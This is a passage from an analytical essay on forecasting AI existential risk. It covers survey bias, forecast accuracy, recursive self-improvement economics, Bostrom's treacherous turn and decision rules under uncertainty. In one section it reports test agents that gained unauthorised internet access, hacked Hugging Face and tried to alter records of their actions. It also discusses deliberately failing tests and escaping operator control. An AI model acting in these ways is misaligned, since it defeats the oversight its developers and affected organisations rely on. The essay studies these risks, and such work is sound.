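Scoring matters more if forecasters' errors lean in one direction, and Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect their forecasts to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and that belief makes it easy to think the change will be for the worse. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Hobbyist forecasters also overlap with effective altruists, many of whom worry about existential risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

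Selection bias is strongest when the public hears from individuals. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, and that people with something to say were the most likely to agree.

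Selection can also work in the other direction. A researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work on it, and so never publish at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Portfolio notes that the sample probably also has too few people from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. The simplest version of the objection is also hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters come from the hobby with the overlap that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but they gave much lower figures than the experts. Selection is a good reason to distrust a survey average, but nobody knows how large a correction to make.

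### The case for giving numbers anyway

Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, and she discloses both. She argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. When an analyst asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "almost certainly not" meant, they gave widely different probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the risk may be "negligible" and that restrictions would increase it, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be.

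But numbers can mislead too. Lina Khan, then chair of the American Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this is about a thousand times higher than an estimate they would call optimistic.

A better reason for using numbers is that they expose contradictions. In one of Hickman's examples, a person puts the risk from AI at about one in a million, gives a 1 per cent chance to a cyberattack by AI that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These opinions don't fit together. A 1 per cent chance of arriving at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least

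0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten times what she started with. Expressed as "negligible", "unlikely" and "more concerned", the same opinions would have seemed perfectly consistent.

Hickman also defends forecasts of unusual events by pointing to their results. On 15 December 2021 Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. By 11 February they had raised it to 70 per cent, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a success for forecasting, but wars have many precedents, and the outcome was known within three months of the December forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted that forecasting works for events of that kind.

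The two sides are closer than they first appear. Hickman thinks policymakers gain most from identifying what would come before a catastrophe, and that the exact spread of p(doom) figures matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI's measurable abilities and its economic effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel of AI experts and superforecasters does some of this by forecasting what will happen if AI progresses quickly or slowly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts expect losses from cybercrime in 2031 to be about 52 per cent higher in the fast case. According to insider.gr's version of a Bloomberg article, the institute also asked in late spring for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That question has the same weaknesses as the one from 2022, whereas anyone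 can check the cybercrime forecast in five years.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability (per cent) | AI experts' probability (per cent) |
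|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| The score it reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2 | 25 |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Participants were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate all technology. AI forecasts have not always been too low either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that a later set of forecasts was mostly close. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The clear exception was a test of cybersecurity skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. An older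 analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of the research literature.

Hickman thinks people who are repeatedly surprised by AI lose credibility when they call it hype. The experts did better on all four questions in the table and were also more worried about extinction. Their better results give only limited reason to trust them about extinction, because all four come from the same burst of progress in AI and are closer to one observation than to four. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

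The benchmark surprises still have some bearing on extinction risk. A person's estimate of that risk depends on how likely she thinks very capable AI is and how dangerous she thinks it would be, and benchmarks mainly concern the first. The skeptics in the 2023 follow-up already thought powerful AI was 90 per cent likely by 2100, so if they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction risk would rise only from 0.12 per cent to about 0.13 per cent.

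An earlier date makes more difference. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that cheap AI able to replace all human labour arrives by 2070. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 per cent among the experts. By these medians, a superforecaster convinced by recent progress that such AI will arrive by 2070 should raise her estimate more than fourfold, to 1 per cent, which is still half the experts' estimate before they made that assumption. The remaining difference concerns what such systems would do to people, which scores in mathematics and reading do not measure. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics would change their minds about this if real systems demonstrated dangerous abilities.

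## How far present evidence supports the scenario

In the scenario, AI systems become much more capable and speed up the research that produces their successors. Some of them act outside their instructions, people lose control of them, and humanity then dies out or permanently loses power over its own future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step needs its own evidence, because support for one "does not automatically support the entire pathway". By late 2026, the evidence for the early steps was strong, but the evidence for the last ones was almost entirely theoretical.

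### Longer and longer tasks

METR tracks AI progress by estimating a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They tentatively extrapolate that AI systems will carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

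In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Five doublings would bring that to 512 hours, about three months of full-time work. If the recent trend continued, the horizon would reach that length by the summer of 2027. At the older, slower rate, it would do so by early 2029.

But METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. The best models were already roughly at that limit that spring, so the measure can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down. A model that succeeds half the time may also be of limited use to an employer. Chan and colleagues note that models that do well on tests don't always make people more productive, and that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

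In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the sceptic El Louadi (2025) saw diminishing returns instead. Yearly spending on AI research and development had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the MMLU exam had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the maximum score is 100 and a model that already gets 90 can gain only ten more points. El Louadi's better point is that fast progress alone doesn't show that AI is improving itself, because progress up to 2025 followed smooth curves and companies achieved it by using ever more computing power.

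### AI that does AI research

The developers' own figures suggest that AI has taken over a large part of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic says AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, though Anthropic used its own models to rate this. OpenAI and Google also say that AI assists with nearly all their technical work.

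It is much less clear how far this speeds up progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several measures that show increases of widely differing sizes. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Self-reported productivity gains were about 4 times in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview and between 1.4 and 2 times in METR's survey of technical workers.

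More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, her week's work takes

0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 ≈ 0.56

of a week, so she is about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days. An automated system did write a paper that passed peer review, but for a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference.

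AI is speeding up some AI research. The fast version of the scenario also requires this acceleration to sustain itself.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their answer depends on three numbers multiplied together:

- The return to research. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms, which is how little computing power they need for a given result, have both roughly tripled every year. So 1 per cent more effort goes with about 1 per cent more efficiency, and this number is 1.
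- The effect of efficiency on capability. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the number 6.5.
- The effect of capability on research. Judging by what engineers have reported since coding agents came out, each point on the index raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, or 0.09.

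The product is

1 × 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.59

The feedback fades because each gain in efficiency produces a smaller one. A 1 per cent gain leads to a further 0.59 per cent, then 0.34 per cent, and so on, approaching a total of about 2.4 per cent. For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

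The result is sensitive to its inputs. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else stays the same, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the present 9 per cent is already above it. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower the return. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and it supports treating the question as open more than it supports answering no.

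*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a similar quantity a reproduction number, epidemiologists' term for how many people each patient infects. In its model, the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1. METR's doubling times therefore can't show whether AI has begun to drive its own improvement.

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after companies had automated AI research completely. If twice the efficiency then means twice as many artificial researchers, only the return to research matters of the three numbers. Progress accelerates if that return is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling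 takes four and a half months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after 17 months.

For two of the three areas, however, the range of plausible values extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more hardware. If experiments on new methods need more computing power as models grow, a shortage could stop the acceleration. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and artificial researchers might not be able to shorten that. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

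The main philosophical critique is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), in which Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim rests on implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives good enough reasons to accept them. He points to slowing improvement in computer chips and to falling research productivity, with more and more researchers needed to keep up the same rate of discovery. He thinks such extraordinary claims need "correspondingly extraordinary evidence".

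The point about chips is weaker against the version Chan and colleagues discuss, in which software improves while the stock of hardware stays roughly constant. The point about research productivity applies directly, because the return to research measures that productivity. Thorstad was right that nobody had good evidence on this in 2022. There is some now, but it is compatible with both his view and the opposite one.

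Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and the narrow ones could improve rapidly without the broad ones. AI may also speed up only some parts of its own development. If a training process has two stages that cost the same, and AI reduces the cost of one to almost nothing, the whole process still costs about half as much as before, and further progress on that stage saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

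However, premise 1 of the argument is only that humans may build a superintelligence, which they could do gradually while directing the research throughout. Someone convinced by Thorstad should expect more time to prepare, but may still expect superintelligence eventually. By contrast, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Most of the data that would test this forecast are inside the AI companies.

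### Systems that act outside their instructions

El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that no AI had shown "autonomous strategic awareness" and that existing models were, if anything, too eager to please. The first claim is hard to defend without qualification after the events of the following summer.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but the agents exchanged messages on an improvised board, gained access to the internet without permission, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and tried to alter the records of their actions. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Chan and colleagues describe the incident, drawing partly on an August investigation by Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk for METR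 and Redwood Research.

There were other such cases that summer. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own tests.

These incidents are direct evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue a task by means their developers have forbidden. They also fit the instrumental convergence thesis, since access to the internet and the cooperation of other agents are useful for many goals, including doing well on a test. Before 2026, the thesis was mainly an argument about hypothetical machines.

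The incidents show less about how AI behaves in general. OpenAI had asked the agents to carry out cyberattacks in a test environment, so they didn't start hacking unprompted. Agents that handle invoices might never do anything similar. There is also no sign that the agents were trying to gain lasting power. An agent that breaks rules to get a better score can still cause great damage, but it may have no reason to resist once the test is over.

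### Losing control and not getting it back

The scenario requires that people lose control and be unable to recover it, but OpenAI did recover control of its agents. According to the company's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

Both sides can cite this sequence of events. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them, and enough records survived for outsiders to reconstruct much of what had happened. But OpenAI took a week to discover that its systems had attacked another company, and did so only after the victim had gone public. A more capable system might have used that week to copy itself to computers that OpenAI didn't control. Chan and colleagues worry about networks of agents that persist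 outside their operators' infrastructure, but they report no case of a permanent escape.

They also argue that automating AI research would make it harder to keep control of AI. People who no longer do the research lose the chance to notice problems and, over time, the skill to fix them. A misaligned system that helps build its successor could pass on its faults. OpenAI has said that its recent models are harder to oversee than earlier ones. El Louadi claims that catastrophic failures have become rarer by orders of magnitude every year, but gives no figures.

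Sienicki and Sienicki describe the question as a comparison between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, restrict and stop them. They warn that neither has an agreed unit of measurement, and that people may still have enough control even if the first grows faster than the second. Claims that control is falling behind are therefore difficult to check. The incidents show that particular safeguards failed, which is a reason to improve them, but nobody knows how a much stronger system would fare against much better safeguards.

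### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

No event so far is direct evidence for the last step, human extinction, though some events bear on whether the conditions for it could arise. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. People live in many different places and conditions, and some would probably adapt. Anyone arguing for extinction has to explain why all attempts to intervene, survive and recover would fail. A superintelligence that deliberately hunted down survivors would explain this, but positing one assumes most of what the argument is supposed to establish.

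People might become permanently disempowered without any disaster, by handing over more and more decisions to AI because it made better ones, until they could no longer take them back. The 26 per cent of research work delegated to AI at Anthropic is an early example. So far it is evidence only that companies delegate quickly when it benefits them. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as existential only if people have no realistic way of reversing it, and Anthropic could presumably give the work back to its employees, at a cost.

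Evidence that a rogue AI could cause human extinction may have no bearing on whether society will become dependent on AI, and vice versa. If engineers found a reliable way to shut down any hostile system, extinction would be much less likely, but a society that had forgotten how to run its power stations without AI might never dare to use that method.

### What a review of the literature found

Academic journals do little to fill these gaps, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). In September 2024, they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI and existential risk. They kept 81 peer-reviewed papers from the 233 results, and at least two of them read each paper. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims".

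Many of the papers assume that AI will eventually become conscious, sentient or aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues object that nobody has shown how more computing power would produce consciousness. They are right to ask for an argument, but the scenario does not depend on AI becoming conscious. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a system can cause harm whether or not it is conscious or hostile.

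Bareis and colleagues also complain that papers often infer general intelligence from success at games and benchmarks, and that several make guesses look precise by calculating dates and probabilities. They add that hardly any discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics. They name Thorstad as one of the few exceptions. Another is Leggett, who compares an AI beyond human control to the existing economic system, in which companies already influence people's behaviour for profit.

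Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. This goes further than their evidence, because showing that authors have argued badly doesn't show that their conclusions are false. As they acknowledge, the two databases don't contain every scientific view, and critics seem to publish elsewhere. Much technical work on AI also appears first as preprints. Their search predates the incidents of 2026 and the papers by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, which do examine limits on computing power, data and time. The finding about politics and infrastructure holds up better, since a superintelligence that needs human-run power stations is easier to stop than one imagined without such needs.

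### When good behaviour counts for nothing

A deeper problem may be that tests cannot reliably show whether an AI system is safe. One could test a system in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. The usual reply, which Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence*, is that a harmful system could behave well until it had power. He called this the treacherous turn. Such a system might also fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's reply to an argument in the philosophy of religion.

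According to a classic argument against the existence of God, suffering that seems to serve no greater good, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire, probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow such suffering. Sceptical theists reject the step from seeming pointless to probably being pointless. They say that humans understand too little of what is good and possible to judge whether suffering is pointless, and that God may have reasons beyond our grasp.

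In both cases, an observation seems to count against a belief about a superior mind. Believers answer that such a mind could have plans we can't detect, so we can't infer how things are from how they seem. Danaher notes that sceptical theists refuse to draw a conclusion from apparent evil, while Bostrom refuses to draw one from apparent goodness. He also notes that God, unlike a superintelligence, is supposed to have created everything.

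Suppose a sceptical theist finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If, for all she knows, the child's suffering serves some greater good, she may have no more reason to help than to walk away. Critics use this case to argue that something is wrong with the sceptical theist's reasoning. Danaher sees two possible outcomes for the parallel reasoning about AI.

The first is that the idea of the treacherous turn leads to absurdity. If a system can conceal its intelligence completely, some existing system may already be doing so, which seems absurd. Danaher suggests the self-driving cars and quiz-playing computers of the time as candidates. The worry resembles David Hume's doubt about whether we can infer tomorrow's sunrise from past ones, which people rightly ignore in daily life. On this view, developers should abandon or revise the idea and go on testing cautiously. They could still worry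 about deception, but the mere possibility of it would not invalidate every test result.

The second is that the idea is right and its defenders haven't taken it far enough. If no amount of good behaviour is evidence of safety, people should shut down all AI research now and hope that no system has already passed the point of danger. Benefits from AI wouldn't reassure anyone, because a system planning for the long term might provide them to win trust. Danaher adds that this outcome is more persuasive for AI than for God. If God made the world, everything in it is some evidence of his intentions, whereas people can learn much less about a machine from a few laboratory tests. He doesn't choose between the two outcomes, and thinks the debate first has to settle how much weight to give to a mere possibility.

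One way to avoid both is to treat deception as a matter of degree. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is deceptive, and that each test would expose a deceptive system 20 per cent of the time. A harmless system always passes. After one pass, the chance of deception is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8 per cent

and after twenty independent tests it is about 0.1 per cent. Good behaviour counts for nothing only if the tests have no chance at all of exposing deception. But the tests have to be independent. A system that can recognise one test may recognise all twenty, and then the last nineteen add very little.

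The incidents of 2026 weaken the case for both of Danaher's outcomes. Suspecting an AI system of concealing what it has done is no longer absurd, because some of OpenAI's agents tried to. But investigators found out, so present systems are not perfect deceivers and testing them is still informative. Bostrom himself allowed for a brief period in which a system has discovered that deception is useful but has not yet hidden the discovery. If abilities improve gradually, developers may see many clumsy attempts before a successful one, though they can't be sure they will recognise which clumsy attempt is the last.

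Both sides also have to treat the evidence consistently. If bad behaviour raises the probability that AI is dangerous, its absence must lower that probability, at least slightly. Someone who cites the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of danger has to accept that a summer without such incidents would have been some evidence of safety. A sceptic who was reassured by the lack of incidents before 2026 should now be less reassured.

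### Observations that would count

The scenario is testable in parts. For each step, some observations would make it more credible and others less.

| Step | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities keep growing | Models complete unfamiliar projects that take people months | New models stop improving at such projects although spending keeps rising |
| AI research sustains its own acceleration | Algorithms improve faster and faster while staff and computing power stay the same | Companies automate nearly all research and progress does not speed up |
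| Systems act outside their instructions | Violations become more frequent, or harder to detect, in more capable models | Violations become rarer in more capable models, including in tests they can't tell from real use |
| People lose control | A system keeps running on computers its developer can't reach, despite serious attempts to stop it | Inspectors reliably find faults that others have deliberately hidden in powerful systems |
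| Humanity dies out or permanently loses power | Institutions find that they can't take back important work from AI | Institutions regularly take such work back without serious harm |

Some of these observations are stronger evidence than others. A system that failed a test on purpose would seem less capable than it is, so the first row is more reliable when developers have also tried hard to train the system to succeed. A rogue program that survived for a month would show that one developer had lost control of one system, and a government might still destroy it. The observations in the last row concern only whether people could lose power permanently. The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues proposed, such as an economy run by machines, are more informative about extinction.

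The lack of an intelligence explosion in sixty years, which El Louadi offers as a reason for scepticism, is weak evidence about the second row. Good predicts an explosion only once machines can do the work of designing machines, and until recently they could do very little of it. If companies automate that work and nothing unusual follows, that will be much stronger evidence against his argument.

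Better evidence could come sooner on this step than on any other, because much of it already exists. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report similar figures to regulators and independent auditors. With a few years of such data, outsiders could estimate whether the product that Cunningham and colleagues put at about 0.6 is approaching 1.

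## How to choose when no probability can be given

Someone who suspends judgement on whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity still has to decide what to fund. Funding nothing is also a decision and needs a reason too. Chappell thinks suspended judgement favours action, because a person who doesn't know the odds can't be confident that they are negligible.

### Chappell's agnostic

Chappell, who calls himself an agnostic about existential risk, argues from the example of a nuclear power station. Someone living near the station may trust that the chance of a catastrophic failure in her lifetime is below one in a thousand and still want it to employ safety engineers. The end of humanity would be far worse, so he thinks society should spend something on preventing it unless people can be extremely confident that it won't happen, perhaps putting its probability below one in a million.

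An agnostic can't be that confident. She doesn't know whether to reason from humanity's record of survival, from what experts think, from the fate of earlier human species that met more intelligent competitors, or from the arguments about each danger. Some of these methods give alarming answers, and unless she can rule them out she has to give them some weight. Suppose she gives 90 per cent of the weight to a method that puts the risk at practically zero, and 10 per cent to one that puts it at 10 per cent. Her overall estimate is then

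0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

She would have to give the pessimistic method a weight of less than one in 100,000 to get a probability below one in a million. Chappell considers about 0.1 to 5 per cent a reasonable probability for an existential catastrophe of any kind this century, and leans towards 1 per cent, though he admits that the numbers are made up. He wants society to devote a modest share of its resources to the problem, far less than 99.9 per cent and more than 0.001 per cent.

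The conclusion is hard to refute because rebutting one argument for danger removes only one of several reasons for concern. But it depends on the weights given to each method. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, criticises the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which a defender gives a disputed claim a modest probability without new evidence and then relies on the high stakes to justify concern. Its examples include Chappell's remark that a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough. Chappell replied that he was using the 1 per cent to illustrate how expected value works, and that a sceptic's low estimate shouldn't be accepted by default either. He is right about the sceptic's estimate, but the agnostic still needs a reason to give the pessimistic method a weight of 10 per cent rather than one in a million, and her ignorance doesn't provide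 one.

*Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) goes further and argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. A person who knows nothing about a subject has no more reason to believe a claim than to believe any one of the ways it could come true. Let x be her degree of belief that AI will cause human extinction. She should also give x to AI causing extinction before 2100, and x to AI causing it in 2100 or later. The probabilities of these two possibilities must add up to the probability of the original claim, so x = x + x, which is true only if x is zero. But she also has no more reason to deny the claim than to believe it, so its denial should get x as well. The probabilities of the claim and its denial must add up to 1, so x would have to be one-half, which contradicts the earlier result that it is zero.

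People who calculate a probability from ignorance may get one that alarms them for no good reason. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines the four survival stories of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne and argues that someone indifferent between the possibilities should assign doom a higher probability than one might expect.

Nobody is completely ignorant about AI, so Norton's argument doesn't rule out weights based on evidence, but it does mean that Chappell's agnostic can't get her weights from agnosticism. She can't be confident that the risk is negligible, but her credence could still range from one in a billion to 10 per cent, and a range has no average for her to act on. Chappell objects that people who refuse to give a number are in effect treating the risk as zero. This is a fair criticism of anyone who leaves the risk out of their calculations, but an agnostic could instead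 report the range and look for a decision rule that works with it.

### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from guessing. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers instead, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

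Lohn's example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. She knows of one star among six sides, so her Belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between them is her ignorance. If pressed for a probability, she might answer 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

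For AI, Lohn suggests that experts give a triplet of numbers that add up to 1:

[C, N, I] = [certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, ignorance]

Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C ÷ (C + N), which ignores I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Very different triplets can produce the same probability. An expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] thinks she has all the relevant evidence and that three-quarters of it points to safety. Her Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25. Another expert, with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], has almost no evidence either way, so her Belief is 0.001 and her Plausibility is 0.997. Yet both would report a p(doom) of 25 per cent, since 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.003) is also 0.25.

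People can also agree about the evidence for catastrophe but differ about its probability. The skeptics and the concerned experts in Rosenberg and colleagues' study began with median estimates of 0.1 and 25 per cent. Lohn points out that the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those figures with the same Belief, 0.0005. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. He accepts that nobody asked the groups about this, and that their stated reasons suggest their Beliefs did differ.

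Using the formula for probability means assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same way as the evidence people have. That assumption is doubtful when the evidence they have amounts to only four parts in a thousand. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, as Norton would expect.

Lohn then combines two imaginary experts who have reached their opinions independently. One is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and the other 20 per cent. The result depends on what they think about the rest. If they are simply ignorant about it, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence for it accumulates, and the combined Belief is

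1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32

with a Plausibility of 1.

If they are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and they partly contradict each other. Multiplying the entries gives three totals:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other totals by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30 per cent reliable, and who therefore multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and counts the remainder as ignorance. The experts' triplets then become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

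| How to treat the remaining 85 and 80 per cent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30 per cent reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30 per cent reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

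Two experts who say "15 per cent" and "20 per cent" can produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. This is a good reason to ask them what they mean, but it is also a problem for the method, because the analyst has to choose a rule for combining their estimates. Both rules assume that the experts are independent, but most people who write about AI risk have read the same arguments. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average and gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] for the two unreliable experts.

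Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and that some produce paradoxes. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99 per cent sure of concussion, and each gives 1 per cent to a brain tumour. The tumour becomes certain under Dempster's rule, which discards everything the doctors disagree about. Lohn also accepts that experts who estimate Belief and Plausibility are still trying to quantify the unknowable, and may be less accurate than with probabilities because they have had less practice. His main aim is clearer communication. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

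These questions are useful, but answering them doesn't settle which action to take. Lohn thinks high Plausibility may lead governments to act more aggressively. But Plausibility is high for any claim that nobody has evidence against. "A pause in AI development would lead to a catastrophe" might also have a Plausibility near 1, so a legislator couldn't use the two numbers to decide which claim to act on.

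### Rules for a range of probabilities

For choosing, it is simpler to start with an imprecise credence, like that of the household with no flood records.

Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, and a donor can say only that its probability, p, is between 0.001 and 0.3. Research costing 1 would cut the probability from p to 0.99p. Her expected loss is 1,000p without the research and 990p + 1 with it, so the research reduces her expected loss by 10p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 0.1.

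| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without research | Expected loss with research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 298 |

Her range includes probabilities on both sides of 0.1, so expected value doesn't settle the matter. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules that could:

- **Γ-maximin** (gamma-maximin) judges each option by its worst expected result. With research that is a loss of 298, and without it 300, so she should fund the research.
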